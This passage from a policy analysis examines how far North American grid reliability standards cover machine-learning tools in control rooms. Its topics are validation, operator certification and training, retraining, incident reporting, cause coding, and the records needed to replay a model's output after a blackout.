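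NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires staff to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". Those controls include password rules, network access and protection against malicious code. Retraining alters the behaviour of the screener, which isn't a security control. For the most important systems, companies also have to test authorised changes before using them, but the test is meant to show that the security controls still work. A retrained screener that finds 90% of dangerous contingencies instead of 99% could pass.

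CIP-010-5 requires companies to verify the source and integrity of software before they install it, where the supplier provides a way to do so. This would help stop an attacker from substituting a doctored model. CIP-013 deals with risks from suppliers, and NERC presented the original version as a supply-chain cybersecurity standard. An auditor can use it to ask how the company assessed a vendor's security, but not what weather conditions the vendor's training data covered. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the supply-chain standards and extend them to certain network-connected equipment, again to deal with security threats.

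The cybersecurity standards do the job NERC wrote them for. They can establish that the company installed the genuine model, but not that the model works well.

### A precedent from planning models

NERC already requires companies to check some models against what the grid did. Under MOD-033-3, which FERC approved in February 2026, planning coordinators must compare their simulations with "actual system behavior" at least once every 24 months. The comparison must cover ordinary power flows and the grid's rapid response to a local disturbance. Reliability coordinators and transmission operators must supply the measurements. MOD-033-2 remains in force until the new version takes effect.

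FERC also approved two definitions that help show what would carry over to a learned tool. Model *verification* means reviewing the real equipment's design and settings to confirm that a model's structure and numbers represent it. Model *validation* means comparing simulation results with measurements to see how closely they match.

An engineer can verify a generator model by looking up the generator's settings. Engineers can't verify a neural network this way because its fitted numbers don't correspond to any piece of equipment. They can still validate it, and validation becomes more important because they have to rely on it alone.

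A company can validate a load forecast against the actual load. Most of the contingencies that a screening tool drops never happen, so the company would have to compare the tool with full power flow calculations and separately check those calculations against real disturbances. Otherwise, a tool that agreed perfectly with a faulty network model would pass.

MOD-033 is an imperfect template in other ways. It covers planning models, not the tools on an operator's screen. A check every two years is also too infrequent for a model that engineers retrain each month, and planning coordinators set their own guidelines for what counts as an unacceptable difference between a model's results and the grid's actual behavior. But MOD-033 establishes that NERC can require such a comparison without prescribing the software.

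Such a requirement can be hard to meet without vendors' support, as a dispute over a related standard, MOD-026-2, shows. NERC proposed that owners of inverter-based plants and certain other equipment supply very detailed models of the equipment's split-second behaviour, but exempted older facilities whose manufacturers no longer support such a model. Six grid operators objected that the exemption shifted the burden to planners and weakened manufacturers' incentive to maintain their models. NERC replied that building substitutes would be costly and could involve risky tests on working plants. FERC sided with NERC, partly because owners have to document that support has ended and planners can use generic models. A utility whose vendor won't disclose how it trained a screener would probably ask for a similar exemption, but its case would be weaker because testing a screener on stored data puts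 no equipment at risk.

### Is technology neutrality enough?

The standards deliberately avoid naming software. When FERC approved the first mandatory standards in 2007, it asked NERC for minimum tools for operators, then clarified that it meant "capabilities, not actual tools or products", because a product could become obsolete. NERC quoted this in 2016 to explain its approach. FERC wasn't entirely consistent, since it called in the same order for voltage studies with "online techniques where commercially available". But it still held to the principle in February 2026, when it described the standards as "objective-based", leaving companies to choose how to comply.

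There is a good case for keeping the standards technology-neutral. A rule written for the neural networks of 2016 would have fitted today's language-model agents badly, and a rule for "AI" would lead to disputes over whether an old regression model counts. A standard for learned models alone would also leave out bad conventional tools, such as the screener that skipped many dangerous contingencies in Manoharan's tests. Under NERC's guidance, a company that buys a tool from a third party is still responsible for the quality of the results.

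This argument assumes the utility is accountable for the result, and much of the time it isn't. The utility must run an assessment on time, have a procedure with three elements, and act on the problems it has identified. A blackout isn't in itself a violation. These requirements work tolerably well with physics-based software, which often produces its own warnings. With a learned screener, the utility has to design the warnings, and it can comply even if they are weak.

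FERC recently refused to let companies be the sole judges in a similar situation. Several of the cybersecurity standards it approved in March 2026 contain an exception for systems that can't perform a required action. NERC's example was a "black box" device with few settings. Companies could have decided for themselves when to use the exception and what protection to substitute. FERC objected that this would remove meaningful oversight, and ordered NERC to develop clear criteria, mandatory reports from companies that use the exception, and an annual summary. Letting companies write their own criteria for a learned screener raises much the same problem.

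The case for neutrality is strongest for the screener, because the existing requirement on quality of analysis already applies to it. New guidance could explain what good criteria look like for a model that always gives an answer. But under NERC's rules, guidance "cannot change the scope or purpose of the requirements", so it could recommend checking a random sample of dropped contingencies but not require it. Guidance would have even less to build on for retraining and day-ahead forecasts, because no requirement covers whether the new model or the forecast is accurate enough. The standards themselves can be revised. ERCOT's *IBRWG NERC Updates* (2026) lists TOP-001, TOP-002 and IRO-002 among those that NERC's drafters were revising in 2026, although the revisions were meant to deal with inverter-based resources.

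The table summarizes how far the standards cover learned tools. It leaves out operator training, which the personnel (PER) standards cover, and incident reports, which EOP-004 covers.

| Matter | Coverage | Main source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing an assessment every 30 minutes | Covered | TOP-001, IRO-008 | – |
| Stale or wrong live data | Covered | TOP-010, IRO-018 | – |
| Responsibility for a vendor's results | Covered | TOP-010, IRO-018 and their guidance | – |
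| Source and integrity of the software | Covered for the more important systems | CIP-010, CIP-013 | – |
| Contingencies that a screener drops | Partly covered | TOP-001 | Whether a learned score counts as an assessment |
| Quality of a learned tool's real-time output | Partly covered | TOP-010, IRO-018 | Minimum criteria and notice to system operators |
| Learned alarm filters | Partly covered | TOP-010, IRO-018 | Important alarms that the filter ranks too low |
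| Fallbacks | Partly covered | TOP-001 and guidance | When to abandon a tool that is still running |
| Retraining | Partly covered | CIP-010, TOP-001 | A test of accuracy before the new version goes into use |
| Day-ahead and longer forecasts | Partly covered | TOP-002 | Limits on error and tests on past storms |
| Validated range | Not covered | – | Any duty to define it or detect when a tool leaves it |
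| Checking learned control-room tools against real events | Not covered | MOD-033, for planning models only | An equivalent for tools that operators use |

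## Do certification and training prepare operators for learned tools?

Most safeguards for learned tools ultimately depend on a person to notice a problem and change course. NERC's personnel (PER) standards set minimum requirements for those people. PER-003 requires system operators to hold a certificate, PER-005 requires companies to train them for their particular jobs, and PER-006 covers staff at power plants. None of these standards mentions learned models. PER-005 comes closest to covering them because it requires companies to recheck operators' abilities when their tasks change.

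### What a certificate covers

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, the text of PER-003-2, requires companies in the three main roles to staff every real-time operating position with a certified system operator. NERC issues four certificates. Only the Reliability Operator certificate qualifies someone to work for a reliability coordinator, and it is also valid for the other two roles. The standard lists the subjects in which operators must show "minimum competency":

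| Subject | Reliability coordinator | Transmission operator | Balancing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness and operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission operations | Yes | Yes | – |
| Protection and control | Yes | Yes | – |
| Voltage and reactive power | Yes | Yes | – |
| Balancing resources and demand | Yes | – | Yes |
| Scheduling exchanges between areas | Yes | – | Yes |
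| Reliability and coordination across the interconnection | Yes | – | – |

These subjects describe work on the grid, but none names the software, learned or conventional, that operators use for it. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that its holder can use a particular company's tools.

An auditor sees a list of the company's real-time positions, the names of the operators assigned to them, their certificates or certificate numbers, and work schedules or logs. From these, the auditor can confirm that a certified operator was at the desk during an ice storm, but cannot tell whether that operator knew the screening tool was operating outside its validated range.

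Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam. NERC's *One-Stop Shop (System Operators Certification and Credential Maintenance Program)* lists content outlines for the four exams, all from June 2023, the year before NERC surveyed companies about AI. No document on the list has AI or machine learning in its title. Learned models are therefore unlikely to make up much of any of the exams, though a question or two could cover them. A continent-wide exam could test general ideas such as distribution shift, but not how one company's screener behaves.

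To keep their certificates, operators must take approved courses. The requirement has long ranged from 140 to 200 hours over three years, depending on the certificate, including at least 30 hours of simulation. Training providers submit courses to NERC for review and have 60 days to report the hours that operators earn. In slides, NERC (2026) announces a plan to move these records to a new vendor's database on 5 November 2026, but no new subject matter for the courses.

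Some courses already cover the loss of tools. The learning objectives of *2023 Systems Operators Conference #1*, for example, include what operators can do without the tools they use for Real-time Assessments. A provider could submit a similar course on tools that still run but shouldn't be trusted, though operators could choose a different one. PJM's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August show that it has its own exam and training requirements for operators at its member companies, so it could act sooner.

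### Could a tool work under supervision, like a trainee?

A footnote in PER-003-2 lets uncertified people perform reliability-related tasks under the "direct supervision" of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for those tasks. A learned tool also does part of an operator's work without a certificate, so the same rule might seem to apply to it.

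The footnote doesn't literally apply to software, because software isn't "personnel". Automatic generation control has adjusted the output of power plants for decades, and nobody has treated it as uncertified personnel. But the footnote could serve as a model for a new rule. The rule would keep a certified operator at the desk whenever a tool took part in a real-time task, and it would make clear who could overrule the tool. It would apply based on the task rather than the technology, so nobody would have to decide whether TenneT's GridOptions is a learned model.

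An operator can supervise a trainee only because trainees work at human speed. The hypothetical screener, which scores 5,000 contingencies every five minutes, produces 720,000 scores in a 12-hour shift, too many for anyone to supervise in any ordinary sense. An operator can also ask a trainee why a contingency is missing from the list, and learn over a few weeks what the trainee tends to get wrong, but the screener's omissions never appear on the operator's screen.

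A rule that gives operators ultimate responsibility is harder to carry over, because an employer could use it to blame them for contingencies they never saw.

Direct supervision probably suits a switching recommendation that an operator has ten minutes to test, but it suits screeners, alarm filters and forecasts much less well. The best person to supervise those tools is the engineer who judges, before they go into use, how well they work and in what conditions.

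### When does a new tool change an operator's task?

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, the text of PER-005-2, requires what trainers call a systematic approach. In outline, a company must:

1. List its own real-time reliability tasks, using a documented method, and review the list every calendar year.
2. Design training around that list and deliver it to system operators.
3. Evaluate the training programme every calendar year and make the changes that the evaluation identifies.
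4. Verify at least once that each operator can perform each assigned task.
5. Verify this again, for any task it adds or modifies, within six months of the change.

The last step could do a lot to prepare operators for learned tools, but PER-005-2 doesn't define what counts as modifying a task. Each company decides that by how it words its task list. One sample task in NERC's guidance is to respond to an exceeded operating limit by following the correct procedure and returning the loading to normal. A company could install a tool that recommends switching actions without rewording that task, because the goal is the same.

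If the company's list instead describes the steps, such as "review the contingency results and choose a remedy", the new tool changes the task, because the operator now has to judge a remedy that software has already chosen. Companies have some reason to prefer the vaguer wording, since missing the six-month deadline counts as a severe violation.

Some duties remain despite the vague wording. NERC's guidance says that a systematic approach identifies the skills and knowledge each task needs. A recommendation tool changes those even if the goal stays the same. An auditor could therefore ask why the yearly evaluation left the training unchanged, though that would be a weaker challenge than pointing to a missed deadline.

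Changes to written procedures are a more dependable trigger. In August 2026, PJM told trainers that changes to Manual 13, its emergency operations manual, had led to updates to operators' tasks. In June, it had sent transmission owners their lists of task opt-outs for the required annual review, according to PJM's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that month. If a company writes a learned tool into its operating procedures, including when to stop using it, the task list should also change.

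Retraining a model is a less obvious change than installing one. The screen and the steps usually stay the same, so most companies would say that the operator's task does too. Treating every update as a change to the task would be unworkable, because a company with 30 operators and weekly updates would have to do 1,560 individual checks a year. A sensible test is whether the operator should now do anything differently. If the new version is slightly more accurate, a short notice is enough. If engineers validated the old version with up to three lines out of service but the new one with no more than two, operators have to switch to the fallback sooner, and the company should check that they can.

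The six-month allowance is generous for a tool that is most likely to fail in winter. A company that installs a screener on 1 October can comply by checking its last operator at the end of March. Checking each operator before they rely on the tool would be safer.

The words "at least once" also create a problem, because an operator who showed in 2018 that they could relieve an overload unaided never has to show it again under this requirement unless the listed task changes. Even if a learned tool's recommendations have since replaced most of that work, the record of the 2018 check will still satisfy an auditor.

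### The 32-hour rule and the simulator

Operators no longer have to complete a minimum of 32 hours of emergency training every twelve months. An early standard required at least five days of training a year, with realistic simulations. PER-005-1, which FERC approved in *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), set the 32-hour minimum. FERC linked the new training rules to the 2003 blackout, after which investigators had found operators poorly prepared for emergencies.

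NERC dropped the minimum number of training hours when it drafted PER-005-2. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (2014), a draft of the standard that includes the drafters' reasons, argues that a company's own analysis of its tasks should determine the hours, and that additional hours could be repetitive. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists no new training standard among those that took effect in April 2026.

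The change has some merit, because 32 hours of dull slides could have satisfied the old rule. But auditors can count hours much more easily than they can judge whether a company has analysed its training needs well. Without a minimum number of hours, practice with learned tools competes for time with everything else on the task list.

PER-005-2 still requires emergency training with a simulator or similar technology, but only at companies that have operating limits whose breach could set off cascading outages, or that have protection systems or operating guides to deal with such a breach. It doesn't specify how many hours of training are required. The simulator must replicate "the operational behavior of the BES" (bulk electric system), but it doesn't have to replicate the control room's software, so a company can comply with a simulator that lacks the learned screener its operators use every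 day. Operators would then practice working without the screener, but they wouldn't practice noticing when it is wrong.

In 2007 FERC also told NERC to find out whether meaningful measures of a training programme's effectiveness were feasible. PER-005-2 accepts trainee feedback, course evaluations and instructors' observations as evidence that the yearly evaluation of training was done. None of this evidence has to show that operators make fewer mistakes.

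### What training would have to add

The rule for power plant staff is closer to what operators need, because it deals directly with automation. Dahlgren explains in *PER-006 and You* that the rule, PER-006-1, requires training for plant staff who control generators in real time. They must learn how the relevant protection systems and remedial action schemes (which automatically take corrective action when particular events occur) affect the plant's output. Dahlgren, who works for a company that runs and services power plants, recommends covering each relay's purpose, its inputs and the action it takes. The standard sets no interval for repeating the training, which Dahlgren takes to mean that staff need more only after the equipment changes.

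An equivalent for learned tools would cover the tool's purpose, inputs, validated range and known mistakes. It would be harder to teach, because a neural network, unlike a relay, has no written list of trigger conditions. Before 2021, a rule required plant operators to be familiar with the "purpose and limitations" of protection schemes. That phrase fairly well describes what users of a learned tool should know, but Dahlgren notes that many people found the rule too vague to enforce. A rule for learned tools would need to cite a specific document, such as the record of conditions in which engineers have tested the tool.

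#### Recognising the validated range

Suppose engineers have tested a screener down to 5°F, with up to three lines out and up to 30,000 MW of load. An operator who knows these limits can see a forecast of 2°F at the start of a shift and arrange the fallback while the control room is still quiet. An automatic alarm might not sound until the cold arrives hours later.

Instructors can practise this with operators at little cost by handing them printed shift briefings and asking which tools they would rely on that night. Some briefings should describe conditions that are each within their limits but that engineers may never have tested together, such as 8°F, three lines out and 29,500 MW of load. In that case, the operator should call the engineer who maintains the tool.

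NERC's guidance recommends performance standards that someone can measure or observe. For example, a company could add this task to its list: "Given a forecast outside the screener's validated range, start the full contingency list within ten minutes and inform the reliability coordinator." An instructor can time the task, and an auditor can look up the result.

#### Practice with the tool failing

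A simulator session should include a tool that stops, a tool that freezes on old results and a tool that keeps producing plausible errors. Operators can usually see that a tool has stopped, and a timestamp may show that its results are old. Plausible errors matter most for learned models, and operators can find them only by checking the tool against something else.

It's hard to put a real learned tool into a simulator. Engineers fitted the tool to measurements from the actual grid, which have noise, gaps and delays, while simulated measurements are often cleaner. Because of this distribution shift, the tool may behave worse in the simulator than on the live grid, or raise constant alarms about unfamiliar data. Operators could then learn to distrust it because of problems the simulator caused.

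Instructors can avoid this by scripting the tool's output, which also lets them choose which contingency it omits. But scripted errors are only the ones instructors imagine. Sessions would be more realistic if engineers replayed mistakes the tool had made in shadow running or in tests on past storms.

#### Practice without the tool

Until there is evidence for a fixed interval, companies could start by switching off their learned tools for an hour during drills they already hold. PJM, for example, scheduled a restoration drill to begin on 5 October 2026 and a grid security drill for 17 November.

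Timing operators as they complete assessments by hand would help fill the gap in the evidence. If a group averaged 12 minutes one year and 19 minutes two years later, on scenarios of similar difficulty, the company would have a warning while the operators could still finish within 30 minutes. The times of one or two people would prove little, because some scenarios are harder than others.

### The people who maintain the models

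PER-005-2 also covers "Operations Support Personnel", who perform outage coordination or assessments for the current or next day, or determine operating limits, in direct support of real-time operations. The outage reviewers at CAISO who use language-model agents appear to fit this definition. Companies must train these staff on how their jobs affect operators' tasks, but the staff don't need a certificate, and nobody has to verify that they can spot a flawed report from an agent.

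A data scientist who retrains a load-forecasting model or a screener doesn't clearly fit NERC's definition of the support staff who must be trained. One who maintains a model that calculates an operating limit arguably does, because that person helps determine the limit. FERC told NERC in 2007 to consider mandatory training for people who support EMS applications, but the definition NERC later wrote doesn't name them.

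The 2003 blackout is a good argument for including support staff in training requirements, because mistakes by support staff at MISO and FirstEnergy helped leave system operators without working tools. A data scientist who installs a new model during a storm could cause a similar problem.

These staff don't need an operator's certificate, but they do need to know what a Real-time Assessment is, which decisions depend on their model, whom to tell before they change it, and that system operators can refuse a planned outage of the tool. A few shifts in the control room would teach them much of this. Operators need to learn about the model too, and trainers can't explain its validated range unless the engineers write it down.

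Training requirements are harder to apply to vendors' employees, who may retrain a model without visiting the utility. NERC's standards bind the registered company, not its suppliers, so the utility would have to require training and advance notice of changes in its contract with the vendor.

### What it would cost in staff time

An invented control room with six desks has to fill 52,560 hours a year. If each operator works 1,800 hours, the company needs about 30. One extra eight-hour day of practice with learned tools each year would take:

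| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| 30 operators × 8 hours | 240 |
| 10 sessions of three operators, each with two instructors | 160 |
| Preparing scenarios | 80 |
| Total | 480 |

That is a little over a quarter of one full-time job, before any cost for the simulator. The day is only a quarter of the old 32-hour minimum, and if NERC approved the course, it could count towards the continuing education operators already need. The expense seems modest for tools that influence decisions around the clock, although a company short of operators may struggle to release them from shifts.

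Briefing operators on frequent updates could take more of their time than the yearly session. A 30-minute briefing for 30 operators takes 15 hours in total, so monthly briefings would take 180 hours a year and weekly ones 780. This is a practical reason to release fewer versions and to brief operators only when they have to do something differently.

Small companies need more hours per operator, because preparing scenarios takes about as long for ten operators as for thirty. In the example, the figure would rise from under three hours to eight. They would benefit most if a vendor or their reliability coordinator supplied scenarios that several companies could share.

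## Could an investigation find a learned model's part in a blackout?

Instructors can replay a tool's past mistakes in a simulator only if someone has found and recorded them. After a large blackout, FERC and NERC would send a team that could demand records. The team could probably work out what a learned model had contributed if the records still existed. For smaller events, regulators depend mostly on companies' own reports, and the forms have no field for a learned model.

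### What companies have to report

NERC's standard EOP-004 requires companies to report certain events to NERC. The U.S. Department of Energy has its own form, DOE-417, the *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, which lists 27 criteria for filing. The deadline is one hour for the most urgent events, such as emergency load shedding of 100 MW or more, and about one business day for many others. A final report with a written account is due within 72 hours. According to the form's instructions, filing under 14 of the criteria also satisfies EOP-004 if the company agrees to share the form with NERC.

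A learned model could fail badly without meeting any of these criteria. The closest criterion is a "complete loss of monitoring or control capability" at a staffed control centre, lasting at least 30 minutes. If a screener drops two dangerous contingencies, the meters, alarms and breaker controls still work, so the loss isn't complete.

This narrow wording seems to have reduced what companies report to NERC about conventional tools too. It took effect in the United States and several Canadian provinces in April 2019. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) found that reported losses of state estimators and contingency analysis were 25% lower in 2019 than in 2018, and 60% lower in 2020. Some of the improvement may be real, because many companies had added round-the-clock support staff. But over those years EMS reports from US reliability coordinators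 fell from eight to two, while reports from Canadian ones rose from four to nine, and the new wording did not yet apply in several other provinces. The numbers are small, but they fit NERC's view that companies stopped reporting partial losses.

Regulators have had a similar problem with solar farms. The New York State Reliability Council notes that EOP-004's thresholds suited conventional generators, so several widespread losses of solar output fell below them. NERC (2026) listed a revised standard, EOP-004-5, for adoption at a mid-2026 board meeting. The American Public Power Association reports that the Department of Energy has already added a criterion for large losses from inverter-based plants. Both sets of rules can therefore change when a new kind of failure appears. But NERC could find the solar losses without a mandatory report because they show up on meters, and it has no similar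 way to find a contingency that a screener left out.

### From a report to a published lesson

Once NERC learns of an event, the event can go through event analysis, in which NERC, its regional entities and utilities study the disturbance. *Reliability 201*, a Texas RE presentation (Penney, 2024), lists the steps. The company and its regional entity put the event in a category and agree on how to study it. The company writes a brief report, and a longer one if necessary. The two then draft any lessons for the industry, close the case and begin assigning cause codes.

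Much of an investigation depends on the company. Under NERC's *ERO Event Analysis Process* (2019), an earlier version of the rules, the company recommends the event's initial category. ReliabilityFirst encourages companies to take part, according to its *Event Analysis & Reporting*.

Category 1h best fits a learned tool. It covers a loss of monitoring or control that degrades a company's ability to make real-time decisions for at least 30 minutes. *Event Analysis Process* (Lee, 2023), whose definitions have applied since January 2024, includes assessing what could happen after a contingency in monitoring, and defines "degrades" as "less-than required functioning" of any component, process or capability. The screener that drops dangerous contingencies in an ice storm would arguably qualify, so the voluntary process covers more than the mandatory report does, though the company would still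 have to notice the problem. A poor day-ahead forecast fits category 1h less well, and NERC would more likely learn of it through its consequences, such as load shedding.

NERC and FERC lead the analysis of the largest and most unusual events. They order companies to preserve data, and they formally request information and publish reports. According to MRO's *Event Analysis*, the company, the regional entity and NERC also carry out a root cause analysis for more significant events. Texas RE doesn't publish reports on minor events, but it looks for anonymous lessons in them.

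Two lessons NERC announced in June 2026 concern a SCADA failover and a loss of telecommunications (*Lessons Learned Posted*, 2026). An earlier lesson describes how a routine software update disabled automatic generation control. A lesson about a learned model could reach other control rooms the same way. But if it left out the vendor and model version to protect the affected company's identity, the vendor's other customers wouldn't know whether they were running the same model.

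### Does any code identify a learned model?

The causes on the DOE-417 form include weather, equipment failures, operator actions and cyber events, but none covers a software error or a bad forecast. Neither counts as a "cyber event", which the instructions describe as an attack. A company could tick "Other" and explain the model's role in the written account, but nobody could count such cases without reading every account.

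NERC's forms are no more specific. An older version of the *Brief Report Template* has a field for how much monitoring or control was lost and for how long, with "40 percent visibility" as an example. That works for missing data, but a plausible wrong answer from a model is hard to express as a percentage of visibility. The *Reference Guideline for Category 1h Events* suggests describing the design of the EMS and the event's root and contributing causes, so a careful company could describe the model there.

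The cause codes are more detailed. Each has three levels. For example, A2B6C04 means an equipment problem (A2), a defective or failed part (B6) and the end of its service life (C04). The top level covers design, equipment, individual human performance, management, communication, training and other problems. Several lower-level codes could apply to a learned model. In the 203 EMS events that NERC had coded for 2018–2020, "software failure" was a contributing cause 56 times, poor data quality 39 times and an undetectable error 36 times.

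None of these codes would separate a learned model from other software. A bug needs a correction to the code, but a model that ran as built, outside its validated range, needs more data, a better alarm or a fallback. If analysts file both under software failure, nobody can use the codes to see whether models are failing outside their validated range more often.

Violations have a separate set of codes. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Cause Coding User Guide* (2024) helps companies and regional entities choose among them, and Texas RE's *Spring Standards, Security, & Reliability Workshop* (2026) lists all 18. None mentions learned models, and the closest is for poor system design or a failure of technology.

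Analysts may also fail to find any root cause, as they did for 68 of the 203 EMS events. NERC gives vendor involvement as one of the main reasons. In the cases involving vendors, the company didn't know what was wrong with the product, but the vendor's patch fixed it. An inquiry into a learned model could also end without a root cause once the vendor had retrained the model.

Penney gives an example of how missing records can stop an inquiry. A relay tripped a healthy line because its settings were too sensitive. The engineer who chose them in 2002 had since retired, and nobody could work out where the engineer's approach had gone wrong, so analysts gave the root cause as insufficient information. They might have to do the same for a model whose developers kept no record of its training data.

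### One bad forecast, four possible labels

Suppose a balancing authority forecasts load with a learned model that engineers retrained last week. The model predicts a morning peak of 40,000 MW, so staff commit 42,000 MW of plants, including 2,000 MW of reserve. The morning is colder than the weather forecast predicted, and demand reaches 43,200 MW. Every plant runs as planned, but operators have to disconnect 1,200 MW of customers.

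The company must file Form DOE-417 within an hour. It can select several causes on the form, and NERC can assign several codes to one event. But the cause analysts treat as the root will affect what the company does next.

| Label | Argument for it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | The morning was colder than forecast | Buy a better weather forecast, or do nothing |
| Human error | The forecaster on duty didn't add a margin | Retrain or discipline the forecaster |
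| Tool failure | The model underestimated demand in the cold | Retrain or replace the model |
| Management | Nobody tested the new version on past cold spells | Test each version before use and keep the old one available |

All four arguments are true, so analysts need to find out which changes would have prevented the load shedding. They can start by running the same model with the actual temperature. Suppose it predicts 41,000 MW. The weather forecast then accounts for 1,000 MW of the error and the load model for the other 2,200 MW. With a perfect weather forecast, staff would have committed 43,000 MW and still been 200 MW short. Correcting only the load model's error would have led them to commit 44,200 MW, which would have been enough.

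Next, the analysts run the previous version of the model with the original weather forecast. If it predicts 41,800 MW, staff would have committed 43,800 MW and nobody would have lost power. That result would strongly support the management label, because a test on past cold spells might have shown that the new version was worse.

Investigators can test the human error label by showing the same screen to several other forecasters. Ruck (2024), in *Human and Organizational Performance*, calls this a substitution test. If most would have accepted the forecast, the label doesn't fit.

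If the company has overwritten the old model and kept only the final forecast, analysts can't run the first two tests. Weather then becomes the easiest cause to name, because anyone can look up the temperature. Ruck, an engineer at NERC, warns that it is "easy to blame the individual human, a failed component, or weather".

NERC's analysts usually look beyond the individual. Of the 1,007 events with an identified root cause, they attributed 41% to organisational problems, 26% to design and engineering, and only 3.6% to an individual's performance. But they identified a root cause in only about 55% of events, so these shares might change if they knew the causes of the rest.

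### What a replay would need

A replay recreates the inputs the model received and the information the operator had at the time. The table compares the records needed for a replay with those the reliability standards require.

| Record | What it would show | Current requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and fitted numbers | Which model produced the output | Software versions for important systems, but not clearly the fitted numbers |
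| Dates and range of the training data | Whether conditions were unfamiliar | None |
| Inputs as received, with times | Whether the data or the model was wrong | Evidence about real-time data quality, which reliability coordinators mostly keep for the current and previous calendar years |
| Output and stated confidence | What the tool recommended or left out | Evidence about the quality of analysis, which reliability coordinators keep for 30 days |
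| What was on the screen | What the operator could have known | No specific requirement |
| What the operator did, and when | Whether the operator followed the tool | Evidence of certain actions, but not of how the operator used the tool |
| What the fallback would have said | Whether another tool would have helped | None |

Analysts have to replay the model with the inputs it received, including any errors. In 2003, MISO's staff corrected a line's status by hand to get their state estimator working. If analysts replayed a learned model with a database that staff had since corrected, the model might give the right answer, and the analysts would miss the cause of the failure.

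The 30-day limit matters most for smaller events, where a mistake may go unnoticed and so no one would order the data preserved. After a major blackout, such an order would probably arrive in time.

The rules for power plants are much stricter. PRC-028, which has no equivalent for the models in control rooms, requires owners of large solar, wind and battery plants to record the sequence of events, electrical faults and the plant's response, all with synchronised clocks. Most existing plants have until 2030 to comply in full. If a recorder fails, the owner must restore it or submit a plan to do so.

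Storage costs don't justify keeping so little. The invented screener produces 5,000 scores every five minutes, which at four bytes each comes to about 2 GB a year. Storing 20,000 input readings with each run, at eight bytes each, would add about 17 GB. A year of both would fit on a cheap memory stick. Screen recordings would take far more space, but a log of which results the software displayed would often be enough. It is harder to keep old versions in a form that still runs and to protect files that describe the grid in detail.

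### Why some models are harder to replay

If a vendor hosts the model, the utility may have only the inputs it sent and the answers it received. The vendor may have replaced the model since the blackout, or may refuse to disclose its training data. A contract can require the vendor to keep old versions and run them for investigators, but the utility has to negotiate this before a blackout happens. Otherwise, investigators may have to test a newer model that no longer makes the same mistake.

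A model that updates itself changes even when nobody installs a new version. If it retrains every week, an investigator who asks for it two months after a blackout will find eight newer versions. Some methods change after every forecast. Adaptive error ranges, for example, depend on the sequence of recent hits and misses, so replaying a forecast requires the state of the calculation at that hour as well as the model.

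Generative models, such as the language models that help review planned outages at CAISO, can give different answers to the same question because they usually choose words partly at random. Suppose one overlooks a conflict between two outages in 5% of its attempts. If investigators run the same case 20 times, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Investigators would need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Repeated runs can show how often the model makes the mistake, but only a saved copy of the original answer can show what the reviewer received that night. An agent may also search a database or call other software before it answers, so the log has to include each query and its result.

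### Europe establishes the facts first

European transmission operators grade incidents from 0 to 3, with 3 being the most serious and including widespread blackouts. One criterion is the loss of control-room tools, which again covers unavailable tools better than tools that give wrong output. An expert panel investigates incidents in the two highest grades and publishes a factual report, then a final report with causes and recommendations.

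This order would work well for investigating a learned model, because the panel could collect the model's version, inputs and outputs before anyone had to decide whether the model, the weather or a person was to blame. But the panel depends on companies to supply the records. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, even some ordinary measurements came too late for the factual report. A panel that asked for a vendor's training data would probably wait longer, and might not get it.

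### Has a learned model already contributed to a grid event?

No published investigation appears to name a learned model as the cause of a blackout. The closest documented case is probably Winter Storm Elliott, when a large error in PJM's learned load forecast left PJM less prepared for the plant failures that followed. PJM still avoided load shedding. FERC and NERC treated the error as a forecasting problem, and their explanation did not include AI.

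That error was much easier to find than a screener's omission or an outage request that a language model should have flagged. Few control rooms use such tools yet, so we should expect few incidents, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the tools are safe. NERC's event analysis programme had recorded 1,855 qualifying events by mid-2024. Without a code for learned models, someone would have to read the reports to find any that involved one.

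### Near misses and the fear of penalties

Most of a screener's mistakes will have no consequences. Suppose it drops two dangerous contingencies in each storm, and each contingency has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening before the storm ends. Only about one storm in 500 will include one of the failures it missed. A regulator that investigates only after a blackout would not find the mistakes made in the other 499.

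NERC already learns from near misses with conventional tools. None of the 220 EMS events that companies reported for 2018–2020 led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load, but NERC still used them to give detailed advice on testing, alarms and backup power. If companies looked for mistakes by learned models, they could report them in the same way.

US aviation does more to encourage reporting. Pilots, controllers and others can send accounts of unsafe situations to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA cannot punish them, which makes it easier to trust. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

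Grid companies have less protection. The regional entities that help analyse events also enforce the standards. A company that reports a screener's omission may worry that it is also admitting an inadequate Real-time Assessment, and its lawyers could reasonably advise it to say no more than the rules require. There is no good measure of how often this happens. The fall in reports after 2019 doesn't prove that companies feared enforcement, since they may have stopped doing paperwork that was no longer mandatory.

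Under full immunity, a utility could install an untested model and then report its failures to avoid a penalty. The aviation scheme's exclusions suggest a compromise. A regulator could protect prompt reports of honest mistakes but still penalise a company that ignored a known fault or concealed records.

Software could file some reports automatically, so that they don't depend on anyone's willingness to admit a mistake. It could report any forecast error above a set size, or any dangerous contingency that a random check finds among those a screener dropped. The number of forecast reports might be manageable. With a 3% threshold, PJM's peak forecast would have triggered only one report in the first 23 days of December 2022.

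## What have regulators asked for so far?

Two authorities have made binding AI rules that cover electricity companies. New York's utility regulator has ordered utilities to list every AI tool they use, and the European Union has adopted requirements that will apply to some grid tools from December 2027. Elsewhere in North America and in Great Britain, companies have mostly received advice about AI, in addition to the general standards for control rooms.

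### NERC's white paper

In November 2024, NERC published *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, a white paper for decision-makers, regulators and the people who use these tools. Companies are not required to follow it. NERC lists it under "Reports" on its website, alongside its regular assessments of the grid, and it therefore carries less weight in an audit than NERC's 2019 guidance on quality of analysis.

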